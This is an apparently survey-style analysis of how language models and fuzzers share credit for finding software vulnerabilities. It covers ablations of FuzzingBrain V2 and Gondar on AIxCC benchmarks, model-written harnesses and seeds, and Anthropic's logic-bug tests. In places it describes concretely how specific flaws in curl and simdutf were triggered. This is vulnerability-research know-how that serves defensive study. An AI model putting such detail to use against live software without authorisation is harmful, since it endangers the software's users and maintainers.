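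Memorized bugs can't explain the gap. The 15 injected flaws were new, and 17 of the AIxCC flaws were unavailable for training before August 2025, which is later than every disclosed training cutoff among the tested models. Some information about the remaining 22 flaws was public, usually a description or a patch. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had memorized all 22, Gondar would have had to trigger at least 19 of the other 32 to reach its total of 41. That is more than twice as many as Jazzer triggered in the whole benchmark.

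Fleischer and colleagues report that Gondar triggers 35 of the 46 bugs that Jazzer misses. This headline figure probably combines results from several models, because the 11 bugs left over match the 11 that no version of Gondar triggered. That suggests the 35 includes every bug that at least one version triggered. The best single version, with 41 bugs in total, must have triggered between 33 and 35 of the 46, so the combined figure exceeds its result by at most two bugs.

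The developers also tested their system on a benchmark they built themselves. Some of them helped to write the analysis of the AIxCC final by Zhang and colleagues, so the two sources aren't independent. The company FriendliAI supported the GLM-5 experiment with API credits. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but objected that its comparisons left out stronger academic fuzzers and analyzers. The authors replied that those tools address complementary problems and left the comparison for later work.

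The AIxCC final provides some independent evidence, because DARPA chose the challenges and scored the results. An early version of Gondar's techniques found seven planted Java flaws there and three previously unknown ones. But that version ran alongside Team Atlanta's other Java tools, so its results don't separate the model's contribution from the fuzzer's. *FuzzingBrain V2* describes another hybrid system that found new bugs in Java projects through Jazzer, but its ablation covers only C and C++.

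Fleischer and colleagues have released Gondar's code and evaluation data and plan to give researchers controlled access to the benchmark. Other groups could then repeat each configuration several times, give Jazzer better seeds, and run the agents with the fuzzer actually switched off.

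## What happens when either fuzzing stage is removed from a C bug finder?

FuzzingBrain V2, a hybrid bug finder for C and C++, found 36 of AIxCC's 40 planted C vulnerabilities. It missed one of those 36 when its developers removed the fuzzer that searches the program broadly, and 17 when they removed the fuzzer that works alongside its agents. The broad fuzzer had been the first to trigger 21 of the 36, but removing it barely changed the total because the agents could find nearly everything it found, though more slowly.

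### How FuzzingBrain V2 searches

The system described in *FuzzingBrain V2* is the successor to FuzzingBrain's AIxCC entry. In a full scan, a planning agent first divides the code that a harness can reach into at most five "directions," each covering one feature of the program, such as reading the chunks of a PNG file. Another agent then reads the functions one at a time, because models that receive several at once tend to miss some. In a delta scan, the changed functions replace the directions.

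When the reading agent suspects a flaw, it records a suspicious point, which names the function and the type of flaw and describes where the problem lies in the function's logic. The description refers to landmarks such as a particular branch instead of line numbers, which models often invent. A verifying agent then checks whether an input could reach the suspicious point and whether the existing safety checks work. It rejects a point only when it is certain.

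The verifier filters out most of what the agents flag. On the 40 vulnerabilities, the agents produced about 1,030 distinct suspicious points, and the verifier passed 96. In a post on daniel.haxx.se, curl's lead developer suspected that the large number of other reported issues was an obstacle for the teams in the final.

The last agent tries to trigger each remaining point. In each of up to 40 attempts, it writes Python code that produces three different inputs. After 15 attempts, it can also use a tracing tool that shows which functions ran on an input and where the run left the intended path.

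### What the models give each fuzzer

The global fuzzer runs in the background and looks for any crash. A model writes seeds for it from the directions and from the suspicious points that the verifier rejected. The rejected points are included because code that a model flagged may be worth exploring even if the specific suspicion was mistaken.

The targeted fuzzer starts when an agent begins working on a suspicious point. It runs each input the agent writes to see whether the program crashes, and it mutates the failed inputs while the model generates its next attempt.

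Neither fuzzer therefore works without a model, and removing the targeted one probably disables the agent too, since the agent would have no way to test its inputs. The paper doesn't say whether the developers gave the agent another way to run them, but the results suggest they didn't. The version without the targeted fuzzer found none of the hardest bugs, and the developers interpret this as evidence for model-guided exploration. The agent and its fuzzer are best treated as one component, the targeted stage. No experiment stopped only the mutation and left the agent running.

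The record of first finds has the same limitation. It credits the targeted fuzzer with a crash whether the agent wrote the crashing input or the fuzzer produced it by mutating an input that hadn't caused a crash.

### The ablations

The test used the 40 planted C vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final, 20 in full scans and 20 in delta scans. Each full scan was limited to four hours and $400, and each delta scan to two hours and $150. The developers classed 12 of the bugs as hard because the flaw lay deep in a chain of calls, another bug crashed the program first, or triggering the flaw took several inputs in sequence.

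| Version | Bugs found (of 40) | Hard bugs (of 12) | Average minutes per find, delta scans | Average minutes per find, full scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Without the global fuzzer | 35 | 8 | 24 | 31 |
| Without the targeted fuzzer | 19 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Without dynamic analysis tools | 28 | 1 | 25 | 27 |
| Without the verifier | 30 | – | 38 | Most scans timed out |
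| Without directions | 29 | – | 12 | 48 |

The average times cover only successful finds. The version without the targeted fuzzer appears six to nine times faster than the full system mainly because it found only the easy bugs.

### Four measures, two different winners

These counts are enough to apply all four credit measures to a real system:

| Measure | Global fuzzer | Targeted stage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
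| First-finder credit | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| Standalone yield | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Leave-one-out loss | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 26 | 36 |

The global fuzzer gets more credit for finding bugs first, but does much worse on every other measure. "Standalone" here means running without the other fuzzing stage; the agents that pick out suspicious points and the model that writes seeds stayed on.

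The Shapley values rest on the assumption that the system would find nothing with both stages removed. Nobody ran that version, but the assumption is reasonable if the two fuzzers are the only parts that run inputs. If that version did find some bugs, each stage's share would fall by half the number found, and the gap of 16 between the shares would stay the same.

Redundancy explains the reversal, and the hard bugs make it possible to work out how much of it there was. Suppose that neither one-stage version found any bug outside the original 36. (The developers mention only one such bug, from a different ablation.) Removing the global fuzzer then lost exactly one bug, and it was a hard one, since the number of hard bugs fell from nine to eight. The global fuzzer could not find that bug without the targeted stage either, because it found no hard bugs at all. The 36 bugs therefore divide as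 follows:

| What finds the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The global fuzzer, but not the targeted stage | 0 |
| The targeted stage, but not the global fuzzer | 16 |
| Either one without the other | 19 |
| Only the two together | 1 |

The targeted fuzzer was the first to find all nine hard bugs that the full system found. Removing the global fuzzer lost one bug, which was therefore not among the 21 that the global fuzzer had found first. The targeted fuzzer found all 21 of those without the global fuzzer.

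The global fuzzer mostly contributed speed. In the full system, the median time to a first find was 3 minutes for the global fuzzer and 12 for the targeted one. The global fuzzer triggered six Wireshark flaws in under 25 seconds each, before an agent could have done much. Without the global fuzzer, the average time per find doubled in delta scans and rose by about 70% in full scans.

The mix of bugs also helped the global fuzzer. Of the 21 bugs it found first, 15 were in the three easy C projects, Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd. In the other projects, the targeted fuzzer was first to find 11 bugs and the global fuzzer was first to find six.

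Other papers still measure each component's contribution by crediting each bug to the component that found it first. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agent writes its assumptions into the program as checks, which a fuzzer then tries to break. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system found 59 bugs on AIxCC projects: 29 through the agent's code review, 21 through broken checks and 9 through ordinary fuzzing. These figures don't show whether the agent would have found the fuzzer's nine bugs later, and the results for FuzzingBrain V2 suggest it might have found most of them.

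### The global fuzzer was a weak fuzzer

The system still found 19 bugs without the targeted stage, but that number underestimates what fuzzing can do. In the reference run by Zhang and colleagues, which allowed more time and three attempts, fuzzers with no model triggered 30 of the same 40 bugs.

The reference fuzzers missed only ten C bugs, so a plain fuzzer with more time and more attempts could have found at least seven of the 17 lost bugs. At most ten of the 17 may have required a model.

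If the global fuzzer had been stronger, removing it would probably also have lost more than one bug. The reference fuzzers found three of the four bugs that FuzzingBrain V2 missed, in libavif, systemd and shadowsocks-libev. The systemd flaw, for example, crashes the program only on the second run of an input, while FuzzingBrain V2 assumes that one input triggers one bug. Together, FuzzingBrain V2 and the reference fuzzers would find at least 39 of the 40 bugs.

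FuzzingBrain V2 found at least nine of the ten bugs that plain fuzzers missed, while the seven AIxCC teams together found eight.

The global fuzzer triggered two of them, the X-Powered-By overflow in curl and an overflow in mongoose, a small web server library. Seeds written by a model are the obvious explanation for the curl crash, since the verifier had already rejected three suspicious points that could supply them. The mongoose crash is harder to explain. It happened in a delta scan, so there were no directions, and the agents had not yet recorded any suspicious points. According to the developers' description, the fuzzer should therefore have had no seeds from a model. Either the system created seeds in a way the developers don't describe, or its fuzzer started with a different corpus from the reference run.

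### The two curl bugs that nobody had found

The targeted stage found both of the curl bugs that all seven teams and the reference fuzzers had missed. One took 67 minutes and about $111, and the other took 100 minutes and about $130.

The more expensive bug requires an encrypted message. Two of the constants that identify protocols in the program share a bit, so an input can reach a handler that the harness was apparently not meant to reach. The agent had to notice this collision, encrypt a message with AES using a key and starting value written in the source code, and send an exact trigger string. For a long time its inputs stopped well short of the flaw. Tracing helped it find the collision, and it triggered the bug after 108 steps.

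The agent used the same kind of search on a third curl flaw. The code looks up the seconds of a timestamp in a table with entries numbered 0 to 59, so a leap second (second 60) makes the code read past the end. But curl's date check rejects most timestamps with a leap second, so the agent tried historical leap seconds one after another until the check accepted one.

Random mutation is very unlikely to solve either problem. Changing a byte of an encrypted message garbles the decrypted output, so the agent almost certainly wrote the crashing input for that bug itself. This is good evidence that a model can find bugs that fuzzers in practice cannot, although flaws in ordinary software are rarely hidden this way.

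### Tracing mattered more than the global fuzzer

Without the dynamic analysis tools, the system found eight fewer bugs, and the number of hard bugs it found also fell by eight, from nine to one. If this version found no new bugs, every bug it missed was a hard one. The agent could still tell whether an input crashed the program, but not how close a failed input had come to the flaw.

For hard bugs, then, the model depended heavily on classical tools, and much more on tracing than on broad fuzzing. The result also supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that tools should check a model's intermediate steps.

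The other two ablations removed parts that use models. Without the verifier, the last agent had to work through many more false leads, and most full scans ran out of time. Without the directions, the agents had no order of priority and spent time on unimportant functions. In both cases, the bugs were missed partly because of the time limit, and a longer run might find some of them.

### Claude Code on the same bugs

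The developers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. It found 26 of the 40 bugs. A person could guide it for up to two hours per challenge, and it received the correct harness and sanitizer.

A strong model with a person's help found 26 bugs, ten fewer than FuzzingBrain V2 and four fewer than the reference fuzzers. That combination therefore doesn't always beat plain fuzzing on C code, although the paper's text doesn't give the number of those 26 that the fuzzers had missed. FuzzingBrain V2 used Opus 4.5 only for planning and a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for most of the work, which suggests that its tools and division of labor account for much of its lead.

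The score of 26 is hard to interpret as a result for a model without a fuzzer, because it depends on the human guide's skill and the paper doesn't state whether Claude Code could start its own fuzzer. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same developers, removed the second problem by keeping the compiled harness out of the model's reach and letting it submit only individual inputs, so that its score would not depend on how long it had fuzzed.

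The result is also specific to that setup. OpenSSF reports that Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.6 found 47 of 51 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final, counting any bug it found in at least one of three trials.

### Advantages over the AIxCC teams

FuzzingBrain V2 found seven more of the C bugs than Team Atlanta, but its developers gave it the correct harness and sanitizer for every bug, while the finalists had to search all the harnesses. Having the correct sanitizer mattered for the integer overflow in dav1d, which only Trail of Bits handled correctly in the final.

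It also had newer models. Carney's slides list GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 as the models FuzzingBrain used most in the final. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, three months after the results.

It seems unlikely that the newer models saw the answers in training. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the triggering inputs, and August 2025 for Opus 4.5. Partial descriptions of the curl flaws were online by October 2025, and Luo and colleagues say the full-scan challenges they used were publicly released in May 2026.

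The developers' knowledge is a bigger concern. They had competed in the final, and three of them also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, which examined every planted bug and why teams missed some of them. They could have designed the system around those failures, even without meaning to. For example, they repeatedly prompt the agents to look for calls through function pointers. Such calls hid the route to two of the curl flaws, though they are common in C programs generally.

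Results on other software make it less likely that the system works only on these bugs. The developers report 41 previously unknown bugs in 19 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of them when the paper appeared. The developers do not report which stage found each bug.

These advantages matter less for the ablations, because every version of FuzzingBrain V2 had the same harnesses, sanitizers and models. But a fuzzer dividing its time among dozens of harnesses might do worse than this global fuzzer did, and an agent would have to read much more code.

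### The bug that only a weaker version found

The version without the verifier found 30 bugs, six fewer than the full system's 36. It missed seven of those 36 but found one that the full system had missed, the last of the five shadowsocks-libev overflows.

The developers attribute this to masking, and think the version without the verifier got past another bug that had been blocking the way. The full system can stop too early when it meets a shallow bug similar to the one it is looking for, which could easily happen with five nearly identical overflows in one function. The overflow isn't especially hard to trigger, since the reference fuzzers found it and Claude Code found all five in the tests by Luo and colleagues. The verifier may therefore have hurt the system in this one case by changing which suspicious points the last agent worked on.

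The other possibility is chance, and the developers don't mention repeating any of the runs. If each of the 36 bugs had a 95% probability of being found again, an identical rerun of the full system would miss about two of them. Losing one bug is therefore no evidence that the global fuzzer helps the system find more, and the bug that seemed to need both stages may not need both. Chance may also explain why the global fuzzer was the first to find 21 bugs in the full system but found only 19 without the targeted stage. The most likely candidates for the missing two are bugs in mongoose and the compression library xz, which it had taken 51 and 40 minutes to find.

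Apart from chance, one possible explanation is that the bug that disappeared along with the global fuzzer may have been a Wireshark bug that the verifier wrongly rejected. The developers write that seeds made from rejected points led to that bug's discovery, and those seeds go to the global fuzzer. But their table credits the targeted fuzzer, so this explanation would require the table to be wrong and the bug to be one of the 12 hard bugs.

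Even repeating only the full system would help. *ToFu* (2026), which tests a fuzzer for servers that offer tools to language models, ran its full system three times with the same saved model output, so that only the fuzzer's choices varied, and ran each reduced version once. It compared totals and types of bugs but not individual bugs, because a 60-second run samples only some of what the fuzzer can reach. A similar test of FuzzingBrain V2 would also have to let the model's output vary, since the agents' choices affect which bugs it finds. The 17-bug loss would almost certainly exceed the variation between runs, but the one-bug loss might not.

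## Do models mainly write harnesses and seeds?

Models help fuzzers largely by writing harnesses and seeds, but this does not fully explain why hybrid systems beat fuzzers alone. In Gondar, for example, the agent that triggered flaws directly added more bugs to the total found than the agent that prepared inputs for the fuzzer.

The value of models' supporting work depends on the job. New harnesses written by models have helped fuzzers find dozens of bugs, many in well-tested software. Model-written seeds make fuzzers faster and sometimes help them find more bugs. Fuzzers with models inside the mutation loop have usually performed worse than ordinary fuzzers.

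### Harnesses

Most of the evidence on models writing harnesses comes from OSS-Fuzz, because AIxCC supplied its harnesses. People had already written harnesses for more than 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects.

Google began using models to write harnesses in August 2023, with the long-term aim of adding projects to OSS-Fuzz without anyone writing even the first harness (Google, 2023). At that point, a model could draft a harness and fix compilation errors. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that by late 2024 a model could also run the harness, correct obvious mistakes, and classify a crash as coming from the library or from the harness itself.

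These harnesses covered 370,000 new lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects and helped find 26 new vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz had already spent hundreds of thousands of hours on the affected projects. One vulnerability, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The documentation for Google's tool, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, later gave a total of 30 bugs, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms.

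The old harnesses had run for years and missed these bugs, so this is close to an ablation with a very long control run. But it does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the new harness. A programmer who wrote a harness for the same function might have found the same bug, in which case the model only saved labor.

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between model-written and human-written harnesses in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*. They took 100 harnesses that people had written for OSS-Fuzz and had three model-based tools, including their own QuartetFuzz, write harnesses for the same functions. All the tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fuzzed each harness in ten ten-minute runs, each from an empty corpus.

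| Source of the harnesses | Working harnesses (of 100) | Lines covered | Cost per harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 17.7% | – |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 | 17.7% | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 | 12.5% | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 | 10.8% | $2.43 |
| QuartetFuzz without the protocol report | 83 | 16.2% | $1.35 |
| QuartetFuzz without probing | 84 | 16.9% | $1.04 |
| QuartetFuzz without call-graph tools | 88 | 17.5% | $1.14 |

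The human harnesses all worked because the researchers chose only faultless ones. Even so, QuartetFuzz matched their coverage for less than two dollars each.

The last three rows are ablations. The protocol report is a model's summary of how to use the library, such as which function to call first and what the caller must free. In probing, an agent writes inputs to try to break its own harness and runs them with a debugger and sanitizers. Without this step, 12 harnesses compiled and ran but never reached the function they were supposed to test. The model therefore needs classical tools to check its harnesses, much as FuzzingBrain V2's agents needed tracing to correct their inputs.

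That experiment measured coverage, but Sheng and colleagues also counted bugs when they used QuartetFuzz on 23 projects. Its 115 harnesses produced 81 crashes. Errors in the harnesses caused 44 of these, and the other 37 looked like real bugs. Rerunning some harnesses with better seeds added five, for a total of 42 reports. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two, and 11 were awaiting review.

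Nobody ran human-written harnesses for the same amount of time as a comparison, so the results show that models can write harnesses that help find new bugs, but not that these harnesses help find more bugs than human-written ones would.

A short test may also undervalue a harness, because the model writes it once and a fuzzer can then use it for years, including on code added later. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) makes a related case for keeping traditional fuzzing at Google. It argues that agents that scan code by themselves often report many false bugs, and that running frontier models continuously over large repositories is too expensive for most projects.

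### Why more coverage need not mean more bugs

Google's figures work out to about one vulnerability for every 14,000 newly covered lines. Most code has no bug that a fuzzer can trigger, and a fuzzer can also reach a bug without triggering it, as in the Magma tests.

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports an extreme case in which better coverage yielded no bugs. In one-hour runs, 75% of the harnesses from its tool, HarnessAgent, increased coverage of the target function, a higher share than for any rival tool. Between 5% and 10% of each tool's harnesses crashed, but flaws in the harnesses caused all of these crashes.

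The choice of target also affects how many bugs a harness finds. QuartetFuzz lists features of a program, such as parsing a PNG image, as possible targets. It ranks them by how many unsafe operations their code can reach, giving less weight to operations deeper in the call chain. Of the 40 bugs that maintainers did not reject, 70% came from the top two targets in each project. On five of the projects, Sheng and colleagues added 25 harnesses for the targets ranked sixth to tenth. These harnesses found no new memory-safety bugs, though they presumably ran some code that the first harnesses had not.

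The same researchers had their agent audit 586 human-written harnesses running in OSS-Fuzz. It found 53 faults. Some repairs greatly increased coverage, by 986% for one OpenCV harness and 14-fold for one in libyaml. But the repairs exposed only two bugs in the libraries themselves. One was a read past the end of a buffer in OpenSSL's DES encryption code, which had been there for more than 25 years. The old harness had called the functions in the wrong order. Each comparison lasted only 60 seconds, so longer runs might find more bugs.

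Some extra coverage also comes from harnesses that call internal functions directly, skipping the checks that normally protect them. An attacker may be unable to trigger a crash found this way through the library's public functions.

A new harness can also find a bug without reaching a new function. In the JSON parser cJSON, a model-written harness found a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google explains that line coverage does not record every program state, and that the same lines can behave differently under different settings. The OSS-Fuzz-Gen documentation on Ecosyste.ms describes the tool's bugs as unreachable with existing harnesses. For cJSON, this must mean that the old harness could not produce the conditions that trigger the bug, since it did reach the function.

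### Seeds

In 2024, Google tried an AIxCC practice challenge with a flaw in the Linux kernel. Even with hours of fuzzing, the flaw was hard to find unless the fuzzer started from seeds close to the solution. The input format was complicated and each run was slow, so Google suggested having a model read the harness and write the seeds, or a script to generate them.

Models can supply seeds in other ways. *SeedAIchemy* (2025) has a model write search queries to find existing files, while the earlier tool G²FUZZ has a model write Python scripts that produce files in the right format.

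The apparent benefit of a model's seeds depends on what they are compared with. *SeedSmith* (2026) tested four fuzzers for 24 hours on Magma's known bugs with no seeds, with the benchmark's ordinary seeds, and with seeds that a model had written to reach particular risky code. Runs without seeds found 5 to 10 fewer bugs than the others. Comparing the model's seeds only with an empty corpus would therefore have credited the model with bugs that ordinary seeds could also have helped to find.

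The ordinary seeds also caught up over time. Runs with the model's seeds found bugs quickly in the first hour and then leveled off, while runs with ordinary seeds kept finding bugs all day. The model's seeds had a clearer lead on ARVO, a collection of reproducible bugs from OSS-Fuzz, but the ordinary runs were again still gaining after the others had leveled off, so a longer test might have narrowed the gap. Both benchmarks use known bugs, so the model may have seen descriptions of some of them in training.

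Other experiments point to the same gain in speed. *Fuzzing* (2025) gave four directed fuzzers three sets of seeds and 24 hours for each known vulnerability. The seeds from its model-based system, RANDLUZZ, triggered the bugs fastest. The simplest alternative set contained minimal seeds, such as the string "_Z3foov" for a program that decodes function names, but the experiment also included seeds from earlier research. *Fuzzwise* (2025) used a weaker comparison for Python programs. Its baselines started from 5 or 50 random seeds and found no errors in 300 seconds, so they should be easy to beat for a model that has read the code.

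The five extra bugs that QuartetFuzz found are better evidence that seeds can help find real bugs. Sheng and colleagues took 14 harnesses that had produced no crashes from an empty corpus and reran them with model-written seeds. Two of the five bugs came from one harness for HTTP requests in mongoose. Ordinary HTTP requests might have been enough to find those two, but the researchers did not try them.

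Seeds also cost more than harnesses. The model cost about $500 for the reruns, or $100 per bug. Writing all 115 harnesses cost about $300, or $8 for each of the 37 crashes reported as library bugs.

Some of what these papers call seeds may really be PoVs. SeedSmith attributes its early lead partly to seeds that crashed the program immediately or almost immediately. The seed generator in the QuartetFuzz reruns was FuzzingBrain's AIxCC system, whose models were built to write PoVs. If a seed crashes the program before the fuzzer changes a byte, the model has found the bug without the fuzzer's help, even though a log could list the crash under the fuzzer.

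### Call sequences in smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. A bug in one can depend on the order in which someone calls its functions, so a fuzzer needs good sequences of calls as well as good values. *EchoFuzz* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the sequences while a fuzzer varies the values.

The paper's example is a fundraising contract with a goal of 20 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. A bug in the function "withdraw" is reachable only after the fundraiser closes. It closes when someone calls "invest" again after the goal has been reached. A call to "refund" in between lowers the total and undoes the progress. Four fuzzers without a model missed the bug. The model worked out the sequence invest, invest, withdraw, and the system triggered the bug within seconds.

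To measure what the model adds, Li and colleagues tested versions that chose sequences at random or by static analysis. They also separated the model's two jobs, which are writing the first sequences and writing new ones during fuzzing for branches the fuzzer has missed. The published totals don't match the paper's own results by dataset, so the table gives both:

| First sequences | New ones from the model during fuzzing | Published total | Sum of the datasets |
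|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 185 | 185 |
| Static analysis | No | 250 | 251 |
| Random | Yes | 303 | 302 |
| Model | No | 306 | 296 |
| Model | Yes | 376 | 356 |

The paper reports that the full system found 50.4% more vulnerabilities than static analysis and 103.2% more than random choice. With the corrected sums, the gains are 42% and 92%. These are still large gains in bugs found, not just in coverage.

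The model's two jobs overlap heavily. Compared with random choice, the model's first sequences add 111 bugs and its later ones add 117, but together they add only 171. Removing the first sequences from the full system therefore loses 54 bugs, and removing the later ones loses 60, so each job would look about half as useful as it does when added alone.

The full system took an average of 838 seconds per contract, and 28% of that went to the model. A fuzzer without a model could use that time to fuzz more, but it probably wouldn't gain much, since the other fuzzers' coverage rose by only 2% to 5% between the first and fifth minutes.

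It is less clear how far the result applies to C or Java. EchoFuzz counts a vulnerability when a contract's behavior matches a built-in dangerous pattern, so not all the bugs it counts are confirmed crashes like those in AIxCC. Contracts are also small enough for a model to read whole, and the model gave usable answers less often for the largest ones.

The gain also depends on the model. On large contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini covered more branches than IR-Fuzz, a fuzzer that uses static analysis, though GPT-4o mini's lead was slight. The other three covered fewer than IR-Fuzz, and the smallest, Qwen2-7B, covered 32% fewer. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. A weak model can be worse than using no model if its sequences replace sensible ones.

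### Mutation, dictionaries and grammars

Mutation is the hardest job for a model to take over, because a fuzzer such as AFL++ can test more than 3,000 inputs a second and a model may need many seconds to mutate one. Lu, Ding and colleagues tried to avoid this delay in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) by running the two in parallel. AFL++ sent inputs to a model and used the altered versions when they arrived, and it was supposed to continue with its own mutations while it waited.

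With no examples in the prompt, the version with Llama 3.3 covered more branches than plain AFL++ on only 5 of 26 benchmarks after four hours. The researchers then tried three more open models on six of the benchmarks. Even with the best model chosen for each benchmark, the system beat AFL++ on only two of the six after four hours. About 35% of requests to the models timed out.

Part of this failure probably came from the setup. On SQLite, the Llama version covered 26.91% of branches after one hour and the same percentage after four, with all three prompts, while AFL++ reached 63.30%. Coverage on six other benchmarks also stayed the same between one and four hours. If AFL++ had continued with its own mutations as planned, coverage should have kept rising. The experiment is good evidence against this design, but weaker evidence that a model's mutations are bad. It also measured coverage, not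 bugs.

A model can also write mutation code, a dictionary or a grammar once, and the fuzzer can then use it at full speed. Several AIxCC finalists, including Team Atlanta, did this, but none published an ablation of it.

Here too, the right comparison is with a simple substitute for the model, such as a dictionary of the program's own strings or an existing grammar for a common format like XML. Neither would help much with the protocols that the AIxCC organizers invented for curl, whose format a model would have to work out from the code.

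### A Unicode function that nobody had fuzzed

In one case from *FuzzingBrain V2*, the model contributed mainly by choosing what to fuzz. The target was a mature library that converts text between UTF-16 and UTF-8. Its OSS-Fuzz harness called the standard conversion function, always with a large enough output buffer. No harness called the function's "_safe" variant, which lets the caller supply a buffer of any size and is supposed to stop when the buffer is full.

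FuzzingBrain V2's planning agent gave the "_safe" functions high priority on the grounds that such wrappers often hide edge cases. The system then wrote a harness that passed very small buffers to one of them. The paper credits this harness to the targeted fuzzer, but presumably a model working with that fuzzer wrote the code. Within 12 minutes, the system had confirmed a heap overflow, caused by a shortcut for ASCII characters that wrote to the buffer before checking for room.

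The paper does not name the library, but it is probably simdutf, the only Unicode library in the developers' list of projects. Debian's copy of the simdutf test file *convert_utf16_to_utf8_safe_tests.cpp* has a test for a bug that fits the paper's description. The test converts "éA" with a two-byte buffer. The é fills both bytes, so code that writes the A before checking for space would put it in a third byte, past the end of the buffer.

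#### The argument for preparation

On this reading, the model built the test and the fuzzer found the bug. The agent flagged a group of functions as suspect, but by the paper's account it did not identify the faulty shortcut or write the input that caused the overflow. When a person writes a harness and OSS-Fuzz later reports a crash, people usually credit the fuzzer with finding the bug, and the same convention should apply when a model writes the harness.

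A simpler tool might also have chosen the function, since a script can list every public function that has no harness. Sheng and colleagues cite Hopper, an older tool without a language model, which covered 93.5% of the functions in the libraries it tested, although about half of its crashes were spurious. QuartetFuzz also ranks its targets with an ordinary formula.

Writing the harness did not take much insight into the bug either. Debian's *safe_conversion.cpp*, a copy of simdutf's own harness for the "_safe" functions, lets the fuzzer choose the buffer size with two bytes of the input. The "éA" test fits into eight bytes in that format, so a fuzzer could probably find the overflow quickly even if nobody suspected small buffers.

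#### The argument for discovery

The bug can also be credited to the model. With the old harness, the fuzzer could have run for another ten years without calling the faulty function. The model supplied both the call to that function and the small buffer, which is the main condition for triggering the flaw. The fuzzer then only had to produce text that was slightly too long, and a model that can write such a harness could almost certainly have written "éA" itself.

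People had also overlooked this condition. In simdutf's test file, a loop that seems meant to try shorter buffers passes the full size every time, so only the tests for this bug use a buffer that is too small. Anyone could have written a harness with small buffers, but nobody had, even though the library was popular and already in OSS-Fuzz. If a human researcher had suspected the "_safe" functions, written a harness with tiny buffers and got a crash 12 minutes later, they would expect credit for finding the bug.

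#### Which reading fits better?

The two readings answer different questions, and both apply to this bug. The model prepared work for the fuzzer, and the fuzzer could not have found the bug without that preparation. A count of "bugs found by fuzzing with model-written harnesses" can therefore include bugs that a fuzzer could not have found on its own.

The discovery reading seems better here for judging what the model added, because choosing the function and the buffer size was harder than producing the text. It would be less convincing if a simpler method would also have found the overflow. Researchers could test this by generating a plain harness for every unfuzzed public function and letting the fuzzer choose all the sizes, with the same budget. If that found the overflow, the model would have saved someone a search through the library. If the fuzzer instead used up its budget on hundreds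 of harmless functions and false crashes, the agent's hunch about "_safe" would deserve most of the credit for the find.

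## Can recent models find and confirm bugs with no fuzzer?

Recent models can find and confirm many bugs without a fuzzer. In a December 2026 test by Anthropic, a model found 11 of 21 old bugs by reviewing source code and none when it worked through a fuzzer. A month earlier, OpenAI reported that its agents had found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, apparently by reading code. Confirming a bug still usually requires running the program. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, a fuzzer still finds vulnerabilities that Google's model-based system misses.

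### Bugs that don't crash

A sanitizer could detect most of the bugs in AIxCC and in the Java and C experiments. Logic bugs, by contrast, break an invariant, a rule the program is supposed to follow, often without causing a crash. For example, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier checks small programs before the kernel runs them. If it approves an unsafe program, the verifier itself has still run normally, so a memory sanitizer would not detect the mistake.

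To notice such a bug, a tool needs an oracle, which is some way of telling a right result from a wrong one. A sanitizer is a general-purpose oracle because it works on almost any program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways for a model to manage without one:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source, infers what the code is meant to do and looks for an input that breaks the rule.
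- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code always obeys the rule. A step it can't justify points to a possible bug. "Informal" means that no software checks the argument.
- In model-assisted fuzzing, a fuzzer does the searching. The rule first has to become a check that the program can fail, and writing that check is a natural job for the model.
- In model-driven symbolic execution, the model looks for suspicious code and a symbolic engine tries to confirm the suspicion.

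The benchmark in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) consisted of 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, got the source code from before the fix. It had to work out the invariant itself in the blind trials, but the researchers supplied it in the informed trials. They ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded.

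| Method | Blind (of 21) | Informed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed, 13 suspected |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods did best by a wide margin. The differences between the two are too small to rank them, and their order reverses in the informed trials.

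#### Why did the simplest methods win?

Anthropic's explanation is that models are good at inferring what code is for, so they can form a hypothesis about a bug and test it. The informed trials fit this explanation. Once Mythos 5 had the invariant, it could nearly always find an input that violated it, so its failures in the blind trials came mostly from not knowing which invariant to test.

Fuzzing gained almost nothing from the same information, so a missing rule was not its only problem. One likely reason is that coverage feedback is a poor guide here, because a program can return a wrong answer while running the same lines that usually return the right one. Even a perfect check can catch the bug only if the fuzzer happens to produce the rare input that triggers it.

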